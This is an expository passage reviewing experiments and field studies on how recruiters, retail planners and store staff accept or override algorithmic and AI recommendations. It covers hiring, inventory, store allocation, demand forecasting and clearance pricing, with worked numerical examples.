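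Dell'Acqua tested the idea with the 181 recruiters mentioned earlier. They judged from CVs whether applicants were good enough at maths to invite for an interview, and the applicants' real scores on an international test supplied the right answers. Some recruiters had no help. The others had an algorithm that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions gave them this figure. After 12 practice CVs with feedback, 32 more counted towards the results. Adjusted for differences between recruiters and between CVs, the averages were:

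| | No algorithm | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per CV | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm made slightly fewer correct decisions than those with the 75% algorithm, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The finding that better AI led to less accurate judgements comes from a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, on which the 75% group did better (p of about 0.05).

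The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent ten seconds longer on each CV than those with no algorithm, while those with the 85% algorithm took about as long as those with none. This doesn't quite match the paper's title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, since it would be at least as accurate to say that the weaker algorithm made recruiters more attentive.

Later accounts have overstated the result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm actually did slightly better than those with none, but the difference was not significant.

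The table also suggests that a company with recruiters like these would gain more from fewer overrides than from a worse algorithm, which is not the lesson usually drawn. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations while spending no more time on the CVs than people without advice. Even when the algorithm was right more than 99% of the time, recruiters rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

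Experience again made people less willing to accept good advice. The near-perfect algorithm raised the share of right decisions by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters, but by only 11 points among more experienced ones. Experienced recruiters benefited more from the 75% algorithm, however, perhaps because they could add more from their own judgement.

### Advice from a language model

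A language model is a neural network that can give written reasons for its advice and use information that would be hard to put into a formula. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what these abilities add to stock decisions. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of three fashion products, with demand taken from real H&M sales. They saw a description of each product, the dates and past demand, and ordered repeatedly over the season.

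Part of the advice came from a standard stock formula. It estimates demand from all past periods, sets a target for total stock and recommends an order large enough to reach it, up to a cap. The formula assumes that demand is stable and that orders arrive on time. The language model received the formula's recommendation and could depart from it.

Baek and colleagues scored each result as profit divided by the profit from serving every customer without ever having leftover stock:

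| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People with both kinds of advice did significantly better than people with only the formula. They also did better than the language model alone and better than people who could only give it general guidance. In most earlier experiments, by contrast, people with a model did worse than the model alone.

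People had more to contribute here than in Cologne or Tilburg because the advice had gaps they could see. Orders for one product sometimes never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. Suppose the target is 500 units, with 100 in the shop and 300 on the way. The formula orders 100, but if the 300 will never arrive, the right order is 400. The language model detected such losses only some of the time, and when it missed them, participants often ordered more than it recommended. They also ordered less of a blazer in summer and more towards autumn, and they reacted to sudden jumps in demand.

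A higher average doesn't prove that anyone gained from combining their judgement with the language model's. Weak players might simply copy it while strong players ignore it. Both groups would then do as well as the better of the two, and the average would rise even though nobody did better than that. Nobody can observe the same person playing the same season both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues derive a minimum share of people who must have gained:

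share who gained ≥ largest value of F<sub>a</sub>(t) − F<sub>b</sub>(t)

Here F<sub>a</sub>(t) is the share of people for whom the better of two scores, their own without the language model and the model's without them, is at most t. F<sub>b</sub>(t) is the share who score at most t when they work with the model. Suppose F<sub>a</sub>(0.5) is 80% and F<sub>b</sub>(0.5) is 40%. Then at least 40% of people must score above 0.5 with the model when neither they nor the model would alone.

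The estimated minimum was 60% for one product, 30% for another and 36% for the third. These estimates are probably too high, because the method takes the largest gap between two curves and each curve came from only about 20 people. The average gain per person was clearly positive for only one of the three products. People without the language model still had the formula's advice, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done entirely on their own.

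It also doesn't establish whether the written reasons mattered, because participants who received the language model's recommendation always saw its reasons too. The improvement may have come from better advice, from the reasons or from both. Such reasons may help a planner notice that the model hasn't accounted for a lost order, but they don't provide process transparency, because they don't show how the network produced the number 400.

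A language model can also give a fluent explanation for a poor order. In 1,320 simulated cases without people, Baek and colleagues found that the language model alone hardly responded to the costs of having too much or too little stock. When a lost sale cost as much as holding an unsold unit for a period, the model had stock left over in 74% of periods. When a lost sale cost 19 times as much, it had stock left over in 76%. With the formula, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60%. The language model also sometimes mistook random variation for a real change in demand, and the formula did better when demand was stable.

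These figures are for Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model. Stronger models released since may catch more of the lost orders and seasonal changes that participants corrected, leaving people less to add.

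## A field experiment comparing a moving average with a machine-learning model

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, which they report in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The participants were employees who decide how many products to send to each store, whereas most participants in the experiments described so far had never managed the products they were forecasting. The employees accepted recommendations more readily from a model they couldn't understand than from a simple rule they understood, and they performed better with the model.

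The company was Tapestry, whose brands then included Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Kellogg's *Research & Publications* page at MIT still listed the study as a working paper in 2026.

### Dividing stock between stores

The employees are called allocators, and MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes their job as maximising sales by getting the right number of items to the right stores at the right time. The shampoo planner could order more bottles, but an allocator mostly divides up stock that the company already has. If she sends eight of the warehouse's 12 handbags to Boston, at most four can go to Chicago, which may lose a sale if it runs out while a bag sits unsold in Boston.

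For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements, according to Brown's MIT Sloan article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

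Altintas and colleagues identify the machine-learning model as a recurrent neural network, the same broad type as DeepAR. They report that the company was switching to it from the moving average at the time. The experiment is therefore unusually relevant to companies replacing a simple rule with a neural network, because it compares the two under the conditions working planners would face.

The models had very different information. Take a store that sells two of a certain handbag in a normal week and eight in a promotion week. With the weights from the shampoo example (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the moving average would recommend the following:

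| Week | Demand | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 8 | 2 |
| One week later | 2 | 5 |
| Two weeks later | 2 | 3.8 |
| Three weeks later | 2 | 3.2 |

One promotion causes errors in four of the moving average's recommendations. A model with a promotion calendar and a longer history could avoid most of these errors if it had learned how promotions affect sales. An allocator who knows about the promotion could also avoid them by overriding the moving average.

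### Acceptance, stockouts and sales

DeStefano and colleagues found that when allocators perceived high uncertainty, they accepted the machine-learning model's advice more and performed better with it, although the two models themselves performed about equally well. According to Brown, overruling the moving average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue.

These are real business results, which most laboratory experiments can't provide. But none of the three measures includes unsold stock, and sending more of everything would improve all of them. Suppose a store's weekly demand for a bag follows a Poisson distribution with an average of three, as it could if customers came independently of one another. If the allocator sends three bags, the store will be short in 35% of weeks and sell 2.3 bags on average. If she sends five, it will be short in only 8% of weeks and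 sell 2.9, but average leftovers will rise from 0.7 bags to 2.1. Whether the extra sales are worth it depends on what the leftover bags could have earned in another store or a later week.

It also matters how well each model would have done if the allocators had accepted everything. The result of a decision process can be split into two parts:

sales with allocators = sales if they accepted everything + effect of their overrides

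Suppose, with invented numbers, that allocators would have sold 1,000 bags by always following the moving average and 1,010 by always following the machine-learning model, but actually sold 960 and 1,000. They sold 40 more bags with the machine-learning model, 10 because the model was better and 30 because their overrides did less harm. The study's argument therefore depends on the finding that the models performed similarly. If the machine-learning model had been much better, allocators could have sold more with it even if their overrides had been equally harmful with both models.

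Establishing that two models perform similarly is harder in a shop than in a simulation, because stockouts hide part of the demand.

An override can also make later recommendations worse, especially those based on a short sales history. Suppose demand at a store is three bags a week, and the moving average recommends three. One week the allocator cuts this to one, and the store sells out. Recorded sales are now 3, 3 and 1, so the next recommendation is 2.0. If she accepts it, the store sells two, and the following recommendations are 1.9, 1.8 and 2.0, which all round to two. The store will be a bag short every week until somebody raises the order. A model with 16 weeks of history might recover from the same mistake. Part of the harm from overriding a moving average may therefore come from the way the average responds to stockouts, even if allocators make no more mistakes with it than with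 the machine-learning model.

MIT Sloan describes the result as less algorithm aversion to the machine-learning model, but an allocator who raises a recommendation from two bags to eight because of a promotion isn't averse to algorithms.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

The acceptance figures don't show why allocators preferred the model they understood less. People can override good advice for reasons unrelated to whether they can see the formula. For example, IESE reports that managers at Zara ignored price recommendations because they were used to watching stock levels, while the software was designed to increase revenue over the whole clearance sale.

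DeStefano and colleagues therefore followed up the experiment with 31 interviews of 14 employees. Two had developed the algorithms, two were managers and ten made allocation decisions.

From these interviews they developed the idea of overconfident troubleshooting, in which someone rejects a recommendation from an interpretable model because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. According to Brown, allocators who received a surprising recommendation from the moving average tried to work out what had gone wrong. They often made up a story linking the model's inputs to its output, then overruled the recommendation because of that story.

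For example, a store might have sold 1, 5 and 3 bags in the past three weeks. The moving average recommends 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.2 bags. An allocator who expected to send 2 sees the 5 and decides that a group of tourists must have come in that week. She replaces the 5 with a 3, gets 2.6, and feels justified in sending fewer bags than the model recommended.

She may be right about the tourists. But if average demand is three bags a week and follows the same Poisson distribution as before, a store will sell five or more in 18% of weeks by chance alone, and one or none in 20%. About three quarters of three-week histories will contain at least one such week, so an allocator who looks for something odd in the inputs will usually find it, even when nothing unusual happened.

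With the machine-learning model, she might reason the same way about the tourists, but she couldn't tell whether the model had already given that week less weight.

Altintas and colleagues summarise the interviews slightly differently, saying that managers used what they knew about the model to confirm opinions they already held. On this reading, the allocator who wanted to send two bags looks for a week that inflated the recommendation but not for one that lowered it. In the example, she questioned the figure of five but not the figure of one. If she had replaced both with three, the recommendation would have been 3.0, hardly different from the original.

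The two descriptions lead to different remedies. If allocators mainly overestimate how well they understand demand, showing them how often their past explanations proved correct might make them more careful. If they mainly look for support for a number they have already chosen, requiring them to list reasons for and against a change before they make it may help. The Tapestry study didn't test either remedy.

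Altintas and colleagues regard the Tapestry result as further evidence for the computational overconfidence they proposed in their bread-shop experiment. That idea is close to troubleshooting, but someone who thinks she can calculate a better order than the algorithm might reject any of its recommendations, while someone who troubleshoots needs something in the inputs to object to. If allocators are troubleshooting, they should object to the moving average's recommendations often after a promotion and rarely after three similar weeks. Records of which recommendations they changed could show which explanation fits better.

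### Social proof from colleagues

The interviews also suggested that allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations partly because they knew that respected peers had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm" and expect it to matter when allocators feel very uncertain.

Following colleagues in this way can be sensible. Suppose an allocator thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model is good. She believes that her colleagues would approve a good model 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. After they approve it, the chance that it is good becomes

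P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The colleagues' approval should raise the allocator's confidence in the model considerably, even though she knows nothing about how it works. But if they would have approved almost any model management showed them, say 90% of good ones and 85% of poor ones, the chance that this one is good rises only to 51%. An allocator who doesn't know how thoroughly they tested the model may give their approval too much weight.

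Colleagues can also improve the model. An experienced allocator on the development team might point out that it needs to allow for promotions, or that it recommends impossible quantities for small stores. The other allocators would then accept more of its recommendations because they make more sense, rather than because of social proof. Researchers could not separate these two benefits of involving colleagues using the acceptance rate alone.

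DeStefano and colleagues developed both explanations after seeing the experiment's puzzling result, and they present them as a refinement of existing theory. The interviews make the explanations plausible but don't test them. Ten allocators from one company may share training and ways of talking about their work, and people don't always know why they made a decision. An allocator who changed a recommendation on instinct might still offer an analysis of the three weeks' sales if a researcher asked why.

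### How much of the difference comes from opacity

Opacity was only one of the differences between the models. The machine-learning model also had more inputs and was more complex, and allocators knew that colleagues had helped to build it. It was new, and the company was replacing the moving average, which allocators may have taken as a sign that the moving average wasn't good enough. Some may also have found a three-week average disappointingly simple, as the expectations account predicts.

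The models' different inputs could explain the higher acceptance even if opacity had no effect. If a promotion is coming and an allocator wants to send eight bags, she will change the moving average's recommendation of two. If the machine-learning model recommends seven, she will probably accept it or change it only slightly, and she would do the same if she could read every equation in the network. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with allocators' initial judgements, but the conflicts may have been larger, or easier to justify, with the moving average.

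The results on performance count against this as the whole explanation. Allocators who overrode the moving average only for good reasons should have done better with it than with an equally accurate machine-learning model. Suppose the moving average misses demand by 2 bags in each of eight ordinary weeks and by 12 in each of two promotion weeks, while the other model misses by 4 every week. Both have an average error of 4. An allocator who halves the moving average's error in the promotion weeks and leaves the rest alone reduces it to

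(8 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 2.8

Allocators can recognise the weeks in which the moving average is likely to be wrong and correct its recommendations, but they can't do this with the machine-learning model, because its errors aren't concentrated in recognisable weeks. Yet Tapestry's allocators did worse with the moving average. This suggests they changed many recommendations they should have accepted, as overconfident troubleshooting predicts. This evidence is indirect, because it depends on how similar the two models' performance was.

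Peer involvement is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute the result to opacity. The experiment compared a visible rule with an opaque model that colleagues had worked on. It had no opaque model without colleagues' involvement and no visible rule that colleagues had helped to test. Suppose allocators accepted 50% of the moving average's recommendations and 70% of the machine-learning model's. At least three explanations would fit these invented figures, but they imply different acceptance rates for the combinations that the experiment left out:

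| Reason for the difference | Visible rule, no peers | Visible rule, peers | Opaque model, no peers | Opaque model, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity alone | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Peers alone | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only both together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

DeStefano and colleagues favour an explanation close to the one in the last row. Brown quotes them as attributing the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with allocators' inability to interrogate the model. If they are right, a company that installs an outside vendor's neural network without involving its own staff shouldn't expect its planners to accept the forecasts more readily than those of a moving average.

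A company could test this quite cheaply by having respected allocators review its moving average and telling only some of their colleagues about the review. If those who were told began accepting its recommendations more often, the visible formula wouldn't be the only obstacle to acceptance.

Experiments that change only what people know about a model provide better evidence of opacity's effect. In both the Cologne and the bread-shop experiments, explaining an interpretable algorithm's calculation tended to make people use it less. These results make it more likely that being able to see how the moving average worked contributed to the result at Tapestry, though they can't show how much.

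The bread shop also provides a check on the role of uncertainty, because DeStefano and colleagues limit their finding to situations that allocators perceive as highly uncertain. The shares of recommendations that Altintas and colleagues' participants adopted in the two markets were:

| What participants received | Stable demand | Volatile demand |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40.1% | 50.1% |
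| Plus the steps of the calculation | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Plus the steps and the reasoning behind the design | 33.5% | 37.8% |

Showing the steps alone lowered adoption by 10 percentage points when demand was stable and by 4 when it was volatile. Showing the reasoning behind the design as well lowered it by 7 points when demand was stable and by 12 when it was volatile. These differences between the markets were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not clearly show that uncertainty makes visible rules less popular. Uncertainty may still matter at Tapestry because allocators who feel unsure have more reason to follow colleagues, whereas the bread-shop participants had no colleagues to follow.

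### If the opaque model had been wrong

Higher acceptance helped at Tapestry because the recommendations were usually good enough to be worth accepting. Suppose an allocator accepts 70 of 100 recommendations instead of 50, and picks the extra 20 at random. If 80% of the recommendations are better than what she would have done herself, 16 of the extra acceptances help and 4 hurt. If only 40% are better, 8 help and 12 hurt. In general, accepting more recommendations at random pays if

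share of better recommendations > loss from a worse one / (gain from a better one + loss from a worse one)

The share has to exceed 50% when the gain from accepting a better recommendation equals the loss from accepting a worse one, and 75% when the loss is three times the gain.

Allocators could do better than this if they rejected mainly the bad recommendations, but neither of the proposed mechanisms helps them recognise these. An allocator who accepts a recommendation because she can't question it would also accept a bad one. An allocator who relies on her colleagues' approval would too, because they approved the model as a whole and haven't seen this week's number. Comparing two models that performed about equally well can't show how allocators would respond to a much worse one.

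The extra inputs could even make some failures harder to notice. Suppose the promotion calendar fails to load, and the machine-learning model recommends two bags for a week in which the store could sell eight. An allocator who knows that the moving average never includes promotions would raise its recommendation. With the machine-learning model, she may assume that two already allows for the promotion and accept it. If this happens in 100 stores, the company loses up to 600 sales. Her colleagues' approval of the model wouldn't help her spot the problem, because they tested it when the calendar was working.

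A visible formula wouldn't necessarily protect the company either. In the apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the formula were, if anything, worse at correcting a large mistake. But they had to spot the problem in an unfamiliar formula, while an allocator who deals with promotions every month would probably know that the moving average leaves them out. A list of the data used for this week's recommendation, with a warning when the promotion calendar is missing, would help her with the machine-learning model too.

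Brown's article advises companies to involve respected employees in developing and testing an algorithm. That is probably good advice if those employees can delay or stop a model that performs badly. If their main role is to reassure their colleagues, their involvement could raise acceptance of a poor model as much as of a good one.

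## Records of planners overriding deployed systems

Forecasting software often stores its own forecast next to the planner's final one, so a large retailer can record millions of decisions within a year. These records show what planners do in their ordinary work, when they have hundreds of products to review and a manager to answer to. But no company in these studies randomly chose which planners would have its model explained to them, so the records can't show whether planners would treat these opaque systems differently if they could inspect them.

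### Large increases and large cuts

The largest data set comes from a European grocery retailer. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analyses 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. The forecasts came from an outside provider's self-learning AI system, which may not have been a neural network.

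Retail planners changed about 5% of these forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Half of the changes improved the forecast, but on average the changes did not increase accuracy. Feddersen's online participants changed at least 62% of their forecasts, but they had only three products to review.

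Price, freshness and discounts were the main predictors of an override. For example, planners paid more attention to expensive products. They also tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. A list of the model's inputs is meant to prevent this double counting.

Large increases, such as doubling the system's forecast, were frequent and often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. Hoberg suspects that planners are too optimistic, which may well be true, but arithmetic could explain part of the difference. An override reduces the error only if demand ends up closer to the new forecast than to the old one. Doubling a forecast of 10 therefore helps only if at least 16 customers come, while halving it helps if no more than 7 come. Suppose the planner has no information that the system lacks, and demand follows a Poisson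 distribution with a mean of 10. Doubling then improves the forecast on about 5% of days and halving on about 22%, so large increases would look worse than large cuts even if planners were equally uninformed about both.

Stockouts could also make the cuts look better than they were, because recorded sales leave out any demand that a store couldn't meet after cutting too far. An unjustified increase does show up in the data, because it leaves unsold goods on the shelf. Researchers can compare cuts and increases fairly only if they estimate the sales the store missed.

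Planners improved forecasts more often when they had private information, but they often made changes without it. KLU reports that knowledge of local events or competitors' actions raised the chance of improving a forecast to more than 70%. Since only half of all changes helped, those made without such knowledge must have helped less than half the time. For example, if a quarter of the changes drew on such knowledge and 70% of those helped, only about 43% of the others did.

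### Switching from a traditional model to AI

The grocery data can't show whether planners would have treated a traditional forecasting model differently. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system.

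People lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, whichever system had made them. But they reacted more strongly to errors from AI, making larger adjustments when it performed badly than when a traditional model performed equally badly. They also adjusted less as a system improved. In this account, written for practitioners, the researchers give the direction of these effects but not their size.

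John Aloysius, one of the researchers, attributes the stronger reaction to people's expectations. They know that AI uses large amounts of data and complex methods, he explains, so they are more disappointed when it fails. This disappointment came from the AI's results, whereas people in the Cologne experiment were disappointed to learn that an algorithm was simple. If a company presents its new neural network as a breakthrough, planners may therefore rely on it more in the first week but reduce their reliance more sharply after the first bad forecast.

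The stronger reaction in the retailer's data could also be due to the system being new. If the old model has missed badly in 20 of 100 weeks, one more miss raises a planner's estimate of its failure rate only from 20% to 20.8% (21 in 101). If the new system has missed badly in 2 of its first 10 weeks, one more miss raises her estimate from 20% to 27% (3 in 11). She would therefore react more strongly to errors from any new system, whether or not anyone called it AI. The experiments are better evidence that the label itself matters, because they could hold performance constant.

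McKinley and colleagues plausibly take the shrinking adjustments as a sign that planners notice when a system gets better, but adjustments can also shrink without any change in what planners think of the system. Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 units and always moves the forecast halfway towards her own estimate. If the system forecasts 70, she adds 15. If an improved version forecasts 90, she adds only 5, although she still gives the system's forecast a weight of 0.5.

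### Lower forecast error and fewer sales at a bakery

Planners at a bakery company accepted a new system much more readily. In *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) followed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months, during which the company introduced machine-learning sales forecasts. The planners quickly began to rely on the forecasts, and forecast error fell, but error rose when they overrode the system.

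The results would favor fewer overrides if judged by the measure most of these studies use, but the forecasts also became lower over time, and sales fell with them. Fahse and Schmitt attribute this to the system's goal of reducing forecast error and thereby overproduction.

A bakery that bakes exactly what it expects to sell will run out on about half of all days. If its model then learns from recorded sales, the forecasts can drift downwards. Suppose daily demand for a loaf is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the bakery bakes 100, it sells 92 on average, because it loses sales on busy days and can't make up for them on quiet ones. If it then bakes 92, it sells 87, and if it bakes 87, it sells 84, even though demand hasn't changed. Each forecast is close to recorded sales, so the drift doesn't show up in the error figures.

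It is uncertain whether this happened at the bakery, because a model can correct for sold-out days and customers may have had other reasons to buy less. Lower sales also don't necessarily reduce profit, since a bakery that bakes less throws away less. Still, people who kept ordering a few more loaves than the system proposed could have been right, even though the extra loaves would have raised the measured error.

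Later work by the same researchers gives a more favorable account of workers who override forecasts. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined almost a million forecasting decisions with interviews at a bakery chain in Central Europe. Workers overrode the forecasts deliberately, drawing on what they saw and sensed on the spot, which the system didn't consider. Some of their motives had nothing to do with economic efficiency. An override made for such a motive can raise the forecast error and still achieve what the worker wanted.

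### Store staff who take sales for demand

People can make the same mistake as a model that learns only from recorded sales. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä report evidence of this from an upmarket European supermarket chain. The chain's system proposed orders by combining a statistical forecast of each product's sales with a newsvendor calculation. The system's vendor kept the algorithms confidential, so the system was a black box to its users regardless of how complex it was.

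In each store, one employee per product group confirmed or changed the proposals. The main data set covers 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready-made meals in three stores. One would expect someone whose shelf has just been empty to order more. Where the system proposed an order, users did the following:

| | No stockout in the past week | Stockout in the past week |
|---|---|---|
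| Proposals | 9,361 | 1,982 |
| Cut by the user | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Raised by the user | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Left unchanged | 79.3% | 75.8% |

After a stockout, users were more likely to reduce an order and less likely to increase one. Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to censorship bias, the tendency to treat sales as total demand even when a stockout has limited them.

Suppose a store opens for 12 hours, has 12 portions of lasagne and sells the last one after six hours. A system that corrects for lost sales typically extends that rate over the full day, so it estimates demand at 24 and proposes an order to match. The employee's screen shows 12 sales, so 24 looks like twice what the store needs, and she cuts the order to 14. The next day the lasagne runs out after seven hours and the screen shows 14 sales. That figure seems to confirm her mistaken cut, but the store couldn't have sold more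 than the 14 portions she ordered.

Another explanation is anchoring, which here means judging a proposal by the size of earlier orders. After a stockout the system may propose more than usual, and the user may cut the order just because it looks large. Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimated the effects of stockouts and anchoring together, along with those of price, package size, weather and other factors. A recent stockout raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points. The overall rate of cuts was 8.6%, counting days without a proposal. A proposal twice the average recent order was about 3.5 points more likely to be cut than one of average size, so anchoring accounted for more of the cuts than stockouts did.

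Cuts made after a stockout did more damage, however. When users cut an order after a recent stockout, the product had an estimated 37% chance of running out before the next delivery could arrive, compared with 15% when there had been no recent stockout. Some products sell out repeatedly whatever anyone orders, so the cuts don't explain the whole difference. But the statistical model adjusts for this, and cutting an order is still estimated to be riskier after a stockout.

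Opacity probably makes this mistake easier. An employee who read "includes an estimated 12 lost sales" next to the proposal would at least know why it was so high. No user in the study saw such a line, so whether it would help is untested.

Özdemir and Tenhiälä also simulated what would have happened if the software had blocked certain cuts. They used later data from two other stores of the chain, where users made 842 cuts and 154 of them preceded a stockout:

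| Cuts blocked | Number | Followed by a stockout | Profit from extra sales | Inventory cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The average profit on a unit was 4.14 times the cost of holding it, so the percentages in the last two columns aren't directly comparable. After correcting for this, blocking cuts that followed a stockout would have brought in slightly more than four times what it cost, while blocking small cuts would have lost money.

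Even the best rule would have blocked 77 cuts that did no harm, some of which may have prevented food waste. The simulation also counts every stockout after a blocked cut as prevented, although some of these products would still have run out later. Shoppers who can't find one ready meal often buy another, which would make the lost sales less costly than estimated.

### Orders during lockdowns

During the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers at a European online grocer seem to have ordered too much and still run out, whereas the supermarket's users ordered too little after a shortage. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) studied ordering at one of the grocer's distribution centres in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*. As in the shampoo example, the ordering rule added a buffer, called safety stock, to the forecast demand until delivery, then subtracted the stock on hand and on order. The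 rule set the safety stock as a multiple of the standard deviation of recent forecast errors. If the standard deviation is 40 crates and the company wants to avoid running out 95% of the time, the multiple is 1.645 and the safety stock is about 66 crates. Purchasing managers found it hard to change the forecasts, but they could easily change the order by changing the safety stock.

Wang and colleagues had no log of the system's proposals, so they inferred its rule from an interview and the pattern of orders, then simulated what would have happened if managers had followed it. In 2020, the share of days on which products were in stock would have been 8.9 percentage points higher, and average inventory would have been lower by about 2.3 days' sales. In the year to September 2019, availability would have risen by only about 3 points. A rule that gave more weight to the latest forecast errors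 would have raised availability by 13.6 points in 2020.

These figures probably make the rule look better than it was, because the simulation treats recorded sales as demand, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 100 customers each wanted one unit of a product on a day when the grocer had only 60, so the simulation assumes demand of 60. If the rule would have stocked 80, the simulation records no shortage, although 20 customers would have gone without. The simulation therefore undercounts the rule's shortages but not the managers'. The two periods also cover different products: 17 kinds of fruit and vegetables before the pandemic, and 28 products in 2020 that also included meat, drinks and toiletries.

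If the finding holds, opacity can't be the whole reason for it, because anyone with a spreadsheet could calculate this safety stock. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a crisis users have no time to learn how an algorithm works, and developers have no time to explain or adapt it. Even a simple rule may then be effectively opaque to a manager who hasn't had time to study it.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, took ordering decisions away from its buyers for some products. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared a system whose orders were final with buyers, who could ignore the algorithm's recommendations. The system had fewer stockouts than the buyers and held less inventory. It used deep reinforcement learning, so this is one of the few records known to involve a neural network. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

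The difference was especially clear during lockdowns, when buyers placed panic orders. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, products managed by people had larger orders but also more stockouts. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, explains that suppliers take longer to fill large orders when every retailer wants more. A later version of the system estimated how order size affected deliveries. For example, it might predict that doubling an order would lengthen the delivery time by 30% and lower the share delivered by 20%. A buyer who normally orders 100 units and receives all of them after ten days would, after ordering 200, receive 160 after 13 days. If the shelf is empty by day ten, the larger order causes three days of lost sales.

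The main comparison ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online supermarket. By the end, algorithms were replenishing more than half of its products, and buyers who had each managed up to thousands of products had 70% fewer to manage. For goods with sales of $10 million a day, the researchers estimated the benefit at $19 million a year with the first version and $31 million with the later one, or about 0.5% and 0.8% of annual sales.

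Alibaba gave the algorithms slow-moving products such as toilet brushes. Buyers kept the top sellers and products with frequent promotions and price changes, which need coordination with the marketing department. They also continued to talk to suppliers, who may give them information that no data set contains. The results therefore don't show that the network would have beaten the buyers on the products they kept. The results also don't show why buyers rejected its recommendations when they were allowed to.

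### Clearance prices at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied software that recommended end-of-season clearance prices to managers at the fashion retailer Zara. Zara let the managers make the final decision and tried to persuade them to follow the recommendations. The software forecast demand and then used dynamic programming, a method for optimising a series of linked decisions, to find the prices that would bring in the most revenue. Managers couldn't easily retrace its recommendations, even though it was not a neural network.

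Zara's pricing software raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. Zara then introduced it country by country and expected managers, whose pay depended on revenue, to follow it voluntarily. In the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of its recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries, where another company ran them. When managers deviated, they usually set a lower price, and often they marked down a product that the software had recommended keeping at its current price.

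The managers were following an older rule, which divided the remaining stock by the latest week's sales to estimate how long the stock would last. With 300 shirts left and sales of 50 a week, the stock would last six weeks, so if the sale had four weeks to run, the manager cut the price. For each extra week the stock was expected to last, the probability of a deviation rose by about 0.9 percentage points. The rule clears the shelves but doesn't maximise revenue. If 80 of 100 shirts would sell at €20 and all 100 at €15, the higher price brings in €1,600 and the lower one €1,500.

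The records give mixed evidence on whether busy people accept advice to save effort. In Zara's own countries, managers were 2.6 points more likely to deviate for each additional price they had to set within a product group. They may have gone back to the rule they knew, which also let them merge price levels and make fewer decisions. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to deviate for each additional price, as the effort-saving account predicts, though the evidence is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers at Zara's headquarters worked alongside colleagues and felt they had to prove themselves. If so, working near colleagues made them less likely to follow the advice, the opposite of what DeStefano et al. described at Tapestry, where respected peers made an algorithm more acceptable.

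Zara changed the software's display twice. In summer 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 it added each manager's percentage for the same week of the previous year. Acceptance of the recommendations in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara owned the stores.

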